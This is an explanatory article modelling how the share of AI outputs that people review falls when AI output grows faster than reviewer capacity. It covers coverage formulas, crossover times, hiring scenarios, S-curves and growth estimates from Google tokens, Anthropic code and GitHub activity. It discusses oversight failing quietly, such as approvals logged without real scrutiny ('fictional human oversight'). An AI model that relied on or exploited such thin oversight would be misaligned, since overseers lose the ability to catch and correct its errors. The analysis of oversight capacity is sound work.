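# How review coverage declines when AI output outgrows human reviewers

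## What is review coverage, and what does a model of it contain?

Review coverage is the share of AI outputs in a period that a person reviews to a stated depth. An output is anything an AI system produces that somebody intends to check before other people rely on it, such as a letter, a summary of a patient's notes, or a change to a program. If an office's AI system drafts 500 letters in a week and the staff review 400 of them to the stated depth, coverage for that week is 80%. Models of review coverage are throughput models, similar to those an engineer might use for a checkout queue. They compare the rate at which outputs arrive with the rate at which people can check them.

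A growing part of the work comes from AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. An agent can therefore complete a long task without anyone watching each step, and one person can start many agents at once.

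Measurements of this work often use two units, tokens and pull requests. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and OpenAI estimates that it averages roughly three quarters of an English word. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a shared body of code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, collaborators can use it to discuss and review the changes before they become part of the project. Reviewers approve or reject pull requests, not individual tokens, so a count of pull requests is closer to the number of decisions they face, while a count of tokens measures how much text exists.

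### Why the share matters

Many rules and company practices assume that a person oversees an AI system and can intervene before its output has consequences. The best-known legal example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems (a category that includes AI for screening job applicants). The July 2026 wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August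 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many outputs a person must read or a minimum time for reading them. Only its fifth paragraph requires a check of individual results. When a remote biometric system identifies somebody, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reads the article as presupposing that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. The article does imply this, since a right to override an output is of little use if nobody has had time to look at it. But Naito's reading goes a little beyond the wording, because an organisation could arguably comply by monitoring the system and checking a selection of its outputs.

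In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its own development work, Anthropic reports that as of May its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, with engineers directing and reviewing. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once the quality of AI code matches theirs. If they then cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, the company warns, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Development slows if the company makes code wait for review. If it merges the code anyway, development continues at full speed, but review coverage falls.

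AI safety researchers traditionally had a different worry. Work on "scalable oversight" started from the fear that AI would produce output too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its output becomes that difficult. Coverage models deal only with volume, so a competent person could check any item in them, given the time.

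### Output, load and capacity

Three quantities make up the basic model, and the definitions follow Naito's.

- Output volume, V, is the number of AI outputs per period that ought to receive review.
- Review load per item, L, is the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth.
- Review capacity, C, is the reviewer time available per period.

Multiplying V by L gives the demand for review, in hours. Coverage is then

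coverage = the smaller of 1 and C / (V × L)

The model caps coverage at 1 because reviewers cannot review more than 100% of the output. Once they have reviewed everything, their remaining hours go unused or go to other work.

V counts only the outputs that an organisation intends to review, not the drafts that an agent discards. V therefore depends partly on policy, and a company can raise its coverage immediately by declaring that some class of output no longer needs review. C is measured in time, not headcount. Hiring, training and better tools can increase it, but Naito notes that fatigue and overload can reduce the effective figure below the nominal one.

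L is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it covers more than reading. Naito divides it into triage, judgment and response. Triage means identifying the kind of statement (a fact, an inference, an opinion, a calculation) and so which standard applies to it. Judgment is the evaluation. Response is whatever has to follow, such as writing a reasoned rejection or fixing the code. L is in practice an average, because the load varies widely between items that count equally towards V. Naito compares two patent applications, one with three claims and a ten-page specification, the other with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references.

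### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewers who each spend 10 hours a week on review. Its capacity C is 1,000 hours a week. Its AI systems produce 2,000 outputs a week, and each needs 30 minutes of a reviewer's time, so the demand V × L is also 1,000 hours a week. Coverage is 100%, with no spare capacity.

Now let output double every year while everything else stays as it was.

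| Years elapsed | Outputs per week (V) | Review hours needed (V × L) | Hours available (C) | Coverage | Outputs reviewed per week | Outputs not reviewed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 12.5% | 2,000 | 14,000 |

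Annual doubling is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not an estimate. Coverage falls in this example even though the reviewers do nothing wrong. In the third year they still check 2,000 items a week, with the same care as at the start. A manager who tracked only completed reviews would see no change and might well conclude that there was no problem.

The reviewers could also respond by reading faster. If they spread their 1,000 hours evenly over every output, they would have 15 minutes per item after one year, seven and a half after two, and under four after three. The organisation could then report 100% coverage because somebody had opened every item, but coverage at the original standard of 30 minutes would be zero. The definition includes "to a stated depth" because a coverage figure is hard to interpret without it.

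Because L is an average, C / (V × L) is strictly the share of reviewing *work* that people can do. It equals the share of *items* reviewed only if those items are typical. If half of the 4,000 weekly outputs after one year need 10 minutes each and half need 50, the average is still 30. Reviewers who start with the short ones finish all 2,000 in about 333 hours and have time left for 800 of the long ones. That makes 2,800 items, or 70%, where the formula gives 50%. The remaining 1,200 are all long, and quite possibly the ones that most needed review. Comparisons between organisations can go wrong in the same way if one lets its reviewers pick the easy items and another does not.

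### Where the models come from

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, January 2026) gives the simplest version of this comparison of rates. It describes software teams in which agents write the code, automated tests run on it, and a person signs it off. G is the rate at which decisions needing approval arise, and H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G stays at or below H, reviewers can understand what they approve. G can grow almost without limit, because a company can run more agents in parallel, whereas H grows at best in proportion to the number of people. In the notation above, G is V and H is C / L, so coverage is H / G whenever G is larger. (In the worked example, H for the whole team is 2,000 items a week.) Romanchuk and Bondar also make the stronger claim that beyond some ratio of G to H, review stops working altogether rather than just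 covering a smaller share of the output, but the coverage formula does not depend on this.

In an August 2026 paper, Naito separates the quantities that H combines. The constraint is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the review load per item and C is review capacity. Naito calls C / (V × L) the "coverage ratio". The separation is useful because it shows that coverage can fall when the load per item rises, even if the number of outputs stays the same. Naito focuses on patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and derives how long such institutions have before compound growth in demand exceeds their capacity.

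The version with the explicit cap at 1 comes from *Execution and Evaluation*, by the labour economist Gan (2026). It assumes that machines can do a share m of the checking at any scale, and applies the capacity limit to the rest. In the letters used above, the fraction of outputs that can be checked is the smaller of 1 and m + (1 − m) × C / (V × L). (Gan uses V for capacity and G for volume.) If machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of their load, the fraction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume doubles, it drops to 40%. When m is zero, the expression becomes the plain coverage formula, which is the right one for human review because a machine check doesn't mean a person has seen the output.

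*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also builds the idea into a much larger economic model, where human "verification bandwidth" is the limit on growth in an economy full of AI agents. The model's "verifiable share" of deployment is similar to coverage, but it depends on the cost of checking as well as the hours available. Work can fall outside this share because checking it is too expensive to be worthwhile, even when somebody has the time.

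The arithmetic in these models is hard to dispute. Given the definitions, a team with half the hours it needs can do half the work. The empirical content lies in the numbers put into the models, and neither of the papers behind the basic comparison supplies them. Naito calls the constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis" and describes the paper's contribution as theoretical. Romanchuk and Bondar say that their argument needs no empirical calibration. Only records of actual reviews can show whether coverage in real organisations has fallen.

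The constraint does not bind equally everywhere. Naito confines the analysis to fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit work. AI-assisted diagnosis in hospitals does not meet the last condition, because the number of cases depends on the number of patients, not the speed of the software. A company's internal code fits these conditions only partly. Tests can verify some of it, and the company chooses how many agents to run, so it could in principle keep V within what its reviewers can handle. The formula still applies, but the company lacks the outside pressure that makes overload look inevitable at a patent office. Competition may well create similar pressure.

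Even with accurate inputs, the formula gives only the share of items that people *could* review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between oversight demand, oversight capacity and oversight achieved. According to the paper, an organisation may have the capacity for oversight but skip it to save money or through negligence. For a typical mix of items, C / (V × L) is therefore best read as a ceiling on coverage. A team with enough hours to review 80% of its items may review only 30%.

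### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage counts the items that receive review but does not measure how good the review was. Software researchers ran into this limitation well before AI wrote much code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) defined "code review coverage" as the proportion of changes that had been reviewed, and compared it with the defects that surfaced in the six months after a release. Across four releases from three open-source projects, with coverage from 39% to 98%, higher coverage went with fewer defects, but it explained a significant part of the difference in only two releases. In the study's statistical models, low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation by reviewers with up to five. These are correlations from three projects, but they fit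 the common-sense view that a reviewer who approves without engaging adds little.

The same study shows that review coverage can be hard to measure. The researchers began with five projects but excluded Android and LibreOffice because they could connect only 2% and 14% of the changes, respectively, to a review. Those low percentages may reflect poor links between two databases rather than low coverage.

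Records can also overstate review coverage. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that an approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer studied the code or only saw that the automated tests had passed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for the extreme case, in which a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. An organisation can log a review for every output even when many of its reviewers are in this position.

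Coverage also does not translate directly into errors. Gan states that his formula describes a limit on capacity, not the error rate of unchecked work. At 50% coverage, half of the mistakes get through only if mistakes are spread evenly and reviewers catch every one they meet. Far fewer may get through if reviewers read the riskiest half of the work, though the share could easily exceed half if they choose the shortest items instead.

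## What path does coverage follow when output compounds and review capacity does not?

The coverage formula describes a single period. To turn it into a path over several years, it needs a growth rate for the demand for review and another for capacity. Naito writes the demand V × L as W and lets it compound:

W(t) = W₀ × (1 + g)^t, where 1 + g = (1 + gV) × (1 + gL)

W₀ is the initial demand, t is time in years, gV is the yearly growth rate of output volume, and gL is the yearly growth rate of the load per item. The two growth factors multiply, so if volume grows by 30% a year and each item takes 10% longer to review each year, demand grows by 43% a year (1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43).

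The load per item can also fall. If better tools cut the time per item by 20% a year while volume doubles, demand for review still grows by 60% a year. To cancel the doubling, the time per item would have to halve every year. After five years, a 30-minute review would have to take less than a minute, at the same depth. Naito treats the sign of gL as uncertain. More accurate AI may make judgment quicker, but he doesn't expect it to reduce triage or the work after a reviewer accepts an output. The argument holds whatever the sign of gL, as long as total demand outgrows capacity.

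Slack, s, is starting capacity divided by starting demand, C₀ / W₀. A team with a slack of 1.5 starts with an hour and a half available for every hour of review it needs. The crossover time, T, is when demand first exceeds capacity. The share of reviewers' hours already in use gives warning of the crossover, since it starts at two thirds in this team and rises steadily, whereas coverage can stay at 100% until T.

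### Fixed capacity

If capacity never changes, the crossover comes when demand has grown by a factor of s:

T = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

If slack is 1.5 and output doubles every year at a constant load per item, T is 0.405 / 0.693, or about 0.58 years, so the team runs out of spare hours after about seven months.

After the crossover, coverage is s / (1 + g)^t, and it halves every ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years. If output doubles yearly, the halving time is one year. The worked example in the previous section had s = 1, so the crossover came immediately. More slack (a higher s) delays the decline but does not slow it. With yearly doubling, a team with a slack of 3 follows the same curve as a team with a slack of 1.5, one year later.

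*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies the same formula to scientific papers and also calculates how falling coverage affects review scores. In its model, reviewers who cannot verify a paper judge it by proxies such as benchmark results or technical-looking prose. If the errors in those proxies vary as much between papers as true quality does, the correlation between scores and quality is 0.89 at 50% coverage and 0.80 at 25%. The scores therefore get worse much more slowly than coverage falls, so the decline may be hard to see in the results.

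These figures are probably a little too high. The equation gives every paper a blend of a verified score and a proxy score, but the text describes reviewers who verify some papers and judge the rest by proxy. If reviewers work as the text describes, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.76. They still fall more slowly than coverage.

### Capacity that grows

Organisations under pressure hire. Naito's main case is linear growth, C₀ × (1 + at), where a is the number of reviewers added each year as a fraction of the original staff. With a = 0.2, a team of 100 adds 20 people every year. The crossover time then solves

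(1 + g)^T = s × (1 + aT)

This equation has no simple formula for its solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. For the team with a slack of 1.5 and doubling output, the crossover comes at about 0.8 years. Hiring at this pace delays it by roughly two and a half months.

Alternatively, capacity might compound at a rate h, as C₀ × (1 + h)^t. If demand grows faster than capacity, the results are

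T = ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

halving time = ln(2) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

The yearly change in coverage depends on the net growth factor, (1 + g) / (1 + h), where g is the yearly growth rate of demand and h is the yearly growth rate of capacity. If demand doubles each year while capacity grows by 20%, the factor is about 1.67, so each year's coverage is 60% of the year before.

The table follows the same team, with a slack of 1.5 and demand that doubles yearly, under five assumptions about capacity.

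| | Fixed | Adds 20% of original staff a year | Compounds at 20% | Compounds at 50% | Compounds at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover (years) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.4 | never |
| Coverage after 1 year | 75% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| After 2 years | 38% | 53% | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| After 3 years | 19% | 30% | 32% | 63% | 100% |
| After 5 years | 5% | 9% | 12% | 36% | 100% |

The second and third columns stay close for several years, so whether hiring is linear or compound matters little at first. The gap grows because 20 extra people are a 20% increase for a team of 100 but only 10% for a team of 200. After five years, the linear team has twice its original staff and 32 times its original demand. Its coverage is 9%, which the team with fixed capacity reached after four years, so five years of hiring delayed the fall to that level by one year.

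Coverage stays constant only in the last column. Coverage below 100% is capacity divided by demand, so keeping it at any level requires both to grow at the same rate. If output doubled every year for five years, a team that began with 100 reviewers and a slack of 1.5 would need about 2,130 reviewers to review everything. A team that accepted 10% coverage would need only about 213, but a year later it would need about 427. A lower coverage target reduces the number of reviewers needed, but not the rate at which that number must grow.

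Review capacity can compound when each submission brings a reviewer with it. Gan reports that reviewed submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, or about 43% a year. Reviews rose slightly faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has received about four since 2021. Reviews kept pace partly because, from 2025, the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, which ties capacity (C) to output (V). The reviews may have become less thorough, though. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers were less confident in their assessments than in 2019. The arrangement also depends on human authors, because an AI agent's output doesn't supply additional people to check it.

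Review capacity might even shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that used to train future experts, leaving fewer people able to check that work later. Gan models a similar process and finds it slow. The number of senior evaluators stays the same until the smaller cohorts reach seniority, and in his illustrative scenario, half of the eventual fall takes about two more decades. He says the prediction remains untested.

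*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), a theoretical model of peer review, describes a quicker mechanism. In the model, reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more science. As research becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones, so the editor finds it harder to direct reviewers to the best work, and each hour of reviewing establishes less. Beyond some point, making research easier to produce no longer increases the time reviewers offer and may reduce it. Achim cites industry data in which the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so total acceptances may not have fallen.

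A shrinking workforce matters more when demand grows slowly. If demand doubles every year, coverage halves in 12 months with constant capacity and in about 11 months if capacity falls by 5% a year. If demand grows by 30% a year, the same fall in capacity cuts the halving time from 2.6 years to 2.2.

### Levels and growth rates

Naito's Proposition 1 states that if capacity grows linearly through hiring, demand compounds at any positive rate and the organisation starts with some slack, demand will exceed capacity after a finite time and then stay above it. The proof compares the two on a logarithmic scale. Compounding demand is a straight line on that scale, while linearly growing capacity is a curve that rises but flattens, because each new group of recruits is a smaller percentage of the staff. The line starts below the curve because of the slack, but it must eventually cross, and capacity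 can't catch up afterwards because the curve keeps flattening.

Rearranging the crossover condition gives

T = [ln(s) + ln(1 + aT)] / ln(1 + g)

The growth rate of demand is in the denominator. Starting slack and hiring are both inside logarithms in the numerator, so large changes in them have modest effects.

The crossover time is finite, but it can be long. If initial slack is still 1.5 and hiring is unchanged, but demand grows by only 10% a year, review capacity at first grows faster than demand. Slack peaks at almost 1.9 between the fifth and sixth years, then narrows, and the crossover comes after just under 22 years. Anyone looking at the first five years of data would reasonably conclude that hiring had solved the problem, and for most organisations' planning purposes it would have.

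Three corollaries follow from the proposition. The first concerns a one-off increase in capacity or a one-off cut in load. If capacity is otherwise fixed, multiplying it by a factor k postpones the crossover by ln(k)/ln(1 + g). A permanent 95% cut in load has the same effect as multiplying capacity by 20. Naito works out both examples for 30% growth, and the other two rows apply the same formula to faster growth.

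| Yearly growth of demand | Delay from doubling capacity | Delay from cutting load by 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 100% (doubles) | 1.0 year | 4.3 years |
| 300% (quadruples) | 0.5 years | 2.2 years |

Growth of 30% a year is plausible for scientific journals. According to Achim, Springer Nature reported slightly more than that for submissions in 2025. At that rate, a 95% cut in review work would offset more than a decade of growth. If output quadruples every year, the same cut would offset only about two years and two months of growth.

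The delays are somewhat longer if the team is also hiring. The team in the earlier example hires 20 recruits a year for every 100 original staff. Doubling its initial capacity moves the crossover from 0.8 years to about 2.1, a delay of 1.3 years instead of the one year without hiring, partly because the number of recruits also doubles.

The second corollary covers changes in the growth rate. If capacity is fixed and the growth rate of demand falls from g to g′ before the crossover, the time remaining is multiplied by ln(1 + g) / ln(1 + g′). A fall from 30% to 15% multiplies it by 1.9. If demand stops growing, the crossover never comes. The third corollary is the compound case above, in which demand overtakes capacity if and only if g is greater than h.

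Naito therefore separates remedies that change a level from a limit on how much each person may submit, which changes the growth rate. The first group includes hiring, training, better tools, a stricter threshold for what needs review, and AI assistance that speeds up reviewers by a bounded factor. He describes these as delaying the crossover "only logarithmically", and slower growth as delaying it "hyperbolically". Each doubling of capacity adds the same delay, while the delay from slower growth increases without limit as growth approaches zero. With a slack of 1.5 and fixed capacity, the crossover comes after 4.3 years at 10% growth, 8.3 years at 5% and about 41 years at 1%.

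Slowing the growth of demand gains little time when there is little slack, because the second corollary only multiplies the time remaining. Suppose the team with a slack of 1.5, fixed capacity and doubling demand can either double its capacity now or cut the growth of demand from 100% to 50%. Doubling capacity moves the crossover from 0.58 years to 1.58, while slowing growth moves it only to 1.0. After the crossover, however, coverage halves every 1.7 years under slower growth and every year with the larger team. Coverage is equal under the two options after 2.4 years, at about 56%. After five years it is 20% with slower growth and 9% with doubled capacity. An organisation that mainly wants to get through the next two years may therefore do better with more reviewers, although the growth rate determines coverage in the long run.

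### If output follows an S-curve

Compound growth can't continue forever, and output might level off early enough to matter. The usual model is the logistic curve, one of several S-shaped curves that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) examine in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. Its growth at any moment is

k × (1 − y / ceiling) × y

where y is the current level and k the early growth rate. When y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As y approaches the ceiling, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

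Let M be the ceiling on output divided by its starting volume, and keep capacity and the load per item fixed. If output would double every year without the ceiling, coverage after the crossover is

s / M + s × (1 − 1 / M) × (1/2)^t

The second part halves every year, as before. The first part stays constant, so coverage settles at a floor of s / M. With a slack of 1.5, the floor is 15% if output eventually grows tenfold and 1.5% if it grows a hundredfold. If output grows by half or less, coverage never drops below 100%.

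In the tenfold case, coverage is 83% after one year, 49% after two, 32% after three and 19% after five, compared with 75%, 38%, 19% and 5% on the compounding path. The ceiling delays the crossover only slightly, from 0.58 years to 0.67. The slowdown also comes late. Absolute growth on a logistic curve peaks when output reaches half its ceiling, and by then coverage has already fallen to twice its floor, or 30% in this case.

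A ceiling on demand helps a team more if the team keeps hiring. Proposition 1 no longer applies once demand stops compounding. Linear hiring always falls behind exponential growth, but it eventually catches up with any fixed level of demand, provided the load per item also stays constant. With 20 recruits a year for every 100 original staff and a tenfold ceiling, coverage falls to a low of about 38% in the sixth year, then recovers to 100% after roughly 28 years.

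In a June 2026 version of his paper, Naito notes that where an institution limits who can produce output, as a hospital does, the review load stops growing once everyone there has adopted AI. This argument for a ceiling is less convincing for software, where a fixed number of engineers can still run more agents each year.

Another possible reason is that AI progress slows down. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data measure how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes half of the time. The fitted curve had its turning point in June 2025, and they suggested that capabilities might plateau soon, but did not firmly forecast it. Capabilities have not plateaued. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant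 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast and increasingly hard for them to measure. In any case, output volume does not depend only on capability. A company could run more copies of a model that had stopped improving, or run out of useful work for one that was still improving.

Sandberg and colleagues explain that early fits of this kind tend to fail because early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. Fits made before the turning point typically place it close to the present, and their estimates of the final level vary wildly. In one family of curves, growth is purely exponential until the halfway point, so even perfect data from before then can't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. The coverage floor s / M therefore can't be known from early records unless there is a separate reason to expect a particular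 ceiling, such as a fixed number of patients.

### How much the inputs matter

Naito calls the mathematics of the proposition elementary. He considers it relevant because rules on human oversight specify what reviewers must do, but not how their capacity is supposed to keep up. The argument would lose its force, he says, if people used generative AI less, its capabilities stopped improving, or machines became able to verify a growing share of the output. These changes would alter g or remove items from V, but the derivation would still be correct.

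When demand and capacity grow at similar speeds, small changes in either growth rate greatly change how long coverage takes to halve. If capacity grows by 15% a year, coverage halves every 5.7 years when demand grows by 30% a year, but every 16 years when demand grows by 20%. An error of ten percentage points in measuring demand growth could therefore be the difference between an urgent problem and one that an institution can leave for a decade. When demand grows very fast, similar uncertainty about capacity growth hardly matters. If demand quadruples every year, coverage halves every six months when capacity is fixed and every 6.7 months when capacity grows by 15% a year.

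## How fast is AI output growing?

The crossover and halving times in the previous section all depend on how fast demand for review grows, and the examples assumed a rate. Real figures for AI output use different units and cover periods from three months to seven years, so they must be converted to be comparable. If output grows by a factor F over m months, its yearly growth factor is F^(12/m), where a factor of 2 means output doubles every year. Converting growth over a short period magnifies small differences. For example, growth of 40% in one quarter becomes a yearly factor of 3.8, while 50% becomes 5.1.

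### Tokens

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports each quarter how many tokens Google's models process through the API, which lets customers' own software use the models. The figure was 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025) and over 10 billion in Google's *Q4 earnings call*. Alphabet's chief executive put it at more than 16 billion in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) and about 22 billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

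The growth factor over the full year is about 4.6, which means doubling every five and a half months. Alphabet rounds its figures, so the true factor could be anywhere between 4 and 5. Single quarters are a much less reliable guide to yearly growth. Quarterly growth ranged from about 38% to 60%, which would compound to yearly factors from 3.6 to 6.6.

The series leaves out Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app. According to VectorShift, tokens across all of Google's products rose from 980 trillion a month in July 2025 to over 1,300 trillion that autumn, 20 times the figure a year earlier. API traffic of 7 billion tokens a minute comes to about 300 trillion a month, less than a quarter of the total. Nearly all of the twentyfold rise happened before July. Over the next three months, the total grew by about a third, which is roughly a threefold rise per year, so a projection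 based on the earlier twentyfold rise would have been far too high.

Google's growth may not be typical of the industry either. Rijo cites estimates by the audience-measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of US prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Those estimates don't cover the API, but if it also won customers from rivals, its growth factor overstates growth in AI use as a whole. But Pichai described Google as "supply constrained" in July, so customers would probably have used more tokens if Google had been able to process them.

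A bigger difficulty is that most processed tokens are not output that reviewers need to check. The total includes the model's input and the reasoning it generates before answering, which users often never see. Agents add a lot of both. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to fix a bug and reads 50,000 tokens of code and notes at each step. It processes a million tokens to produce a change that might be 500 tokens long. If it takes 40 steps next time, the token count doubles, but the reviewer still has one short change to read.

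This overhead makes the amount of token traffic nearly useless as a measure of review demand, but it distorts the growth factor only if the overhead's share of tokens changes. If the share of tokens that end up in something a person should review stays at 1%, reviewable output grows as fast as tokens do. If that share falls from 2% to 1% over the year, a 4.6-fold increase in tokens is only a 2.3-fold increase in reviewable output. The share is probably falling, because agents are taking over work that people used to do with a single question and answer, so 4.6 is more likely to overstate than understate the growth of reviewable text.

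### Code

Code is closer to what reviewers face. In its June account of its development work, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

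If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew 5.6-fold in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 1,000 in a year. That is hard to believe, because the first eightfold rise took from the start of 2025 until the second quarter of 2026.

The definitions may well differ. The June figure counts lines merged into the company's codebase. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. It also doesn't specify how much of the code reaches production without human editing. Anthropic had already used two counts in June. Its figure of more than 80% for Claude's share of the code covered only lines merged to production, while its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The prospectus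 puts Claude's share at over 90%, which looks more like the wider count. However, a chart in the June account labels the merged lines "code contributed", so the wording alone doesn't show whether the definitions differ.

Claude's share of the code adds to the doubt. If Claude wrote 90% of a volume 45 times the 2024 level, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are surely not typing that much. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, or the count includes a lot of code that other programs generate automatically. Anthropic acknowledged in June that such code was among the lines it did not attribute to Claude. The jump from 8 to 45 probably reflects both real growth and wider counting, but outsiders can't separate the two without a definition of "contribution".

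The yearly factor also depends on when the growth began. Measured from the middle of 2024, the eightfold rise is a factor of 3.0 a year. But Anthropic's lines per engineer were flat until 2025, so all of the growth happened in less than a year and a half, which gives a factor of 4.5 a year. The higher number better describes the recent pace. The same two calculations give 6.0 and 10.4 for the 45-fold figure.

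Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) models how eight times as much code would affect research if each line were as good and concise as before. In all his models, a researcher's effective output more than doubles, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

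These corrections matter less for review than for productivity, because padding adds no useful work but reviewers still have to read it. Line counts still overstate demand for review when they include code that nobody plans to read, or changes that take very little time per line. For example, an agent that renames a function in 1,000 files changes thousands of lines, but a reviewer can understand the change in a minute or two.

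AI also produces changes that people would not have made. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. AI speeds up other projects. Pichai reported in July that a team working on Google's Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year code restructuring in three months. The total amount of code to review may be the same, but it arrives eight times as fast during those three months.

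### Activity on GitHub

GitHub hosts a large part of the world's software, so its totals reflect activity beyond a single company. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. The midpoint of 2025 is a year before mid-2026, so the pace of commits grew about 14-fold in a year.

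Commit counts are a poor guide to review demand, because people usually review pull requests, and one pull request can contain a single commit or fifty. An agent that commits after every step produces more commits for the same change. Most of this activity may also not be public. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million commits a week, or 4.5% of all public commits. That implies about 58 million public commits a week, around a fifth of the 275 million if both figures describe the same period.

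Counts of pull requests by agents would be a better measure, but they are recent and incomplete. Amplifying (2026), which tracks traces of coding agents in shared code, found that the agent Devin opened 7,845 pull requests a week, up from 680 the previous September. That is an increase by a factor of 11.5, or about 14 a year if the figures are eleven months apart. Amplifying itself gives a factor of 13.7. But Devin started from a small base, and some of its users may have switched from other agents.

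Changes in labelling can also look like growth. Cursor, a much larger coding product, signed almost none of its commits before February 2026 and now signs between 250,000 and 350,000 a week. The number of signed commits would have risen sharply even if Cursor's users had produced the same amount of code throughout.

### Task length and agent hours

METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months, down from every seven, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 8. Anthropic's own models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

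Longer tasks make each output larger rather than adding outputs, so the factor of 8 does not directly measure growth in V. The effect on review depends on how a team uses the new ability. Suppose agents complete 80 one-hour tasks a week, and then improve enough to take on eight-hour tasks. If the team has the same total work to do, it now gets 10 outputs a week instead of 80. If each takes eight times as long to review, demand is unchanged. If each takes only four times as long, because the reviewer learns the background once instead of eight times, demand halves. But if the team uses the agents to complete 80 eight-hour tasks a week, V stays the same, and both L and demand rise by a factor of four to eight.

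L also doesn't have to follow task length closely. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. A reviewer can check a change to one setting quickly, however long it took to find. A new payment system that took the same three days to build would take far longer to review.

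Multiplying the growth in task length by the growth in lines of code would also be a mistake. Larger tasks are one reason engineers merge more lines, so the product would count the same growth twice. If V is the number of lines, L is the time per line, which longer tasks do not necessarily raise.

Task length can affect V indirectly, because models that fail less often produce more work worth submitting. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If engineers started the same number of these tasks throughout, the number of successful results would have almost tripled. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so this source can add little more growth.

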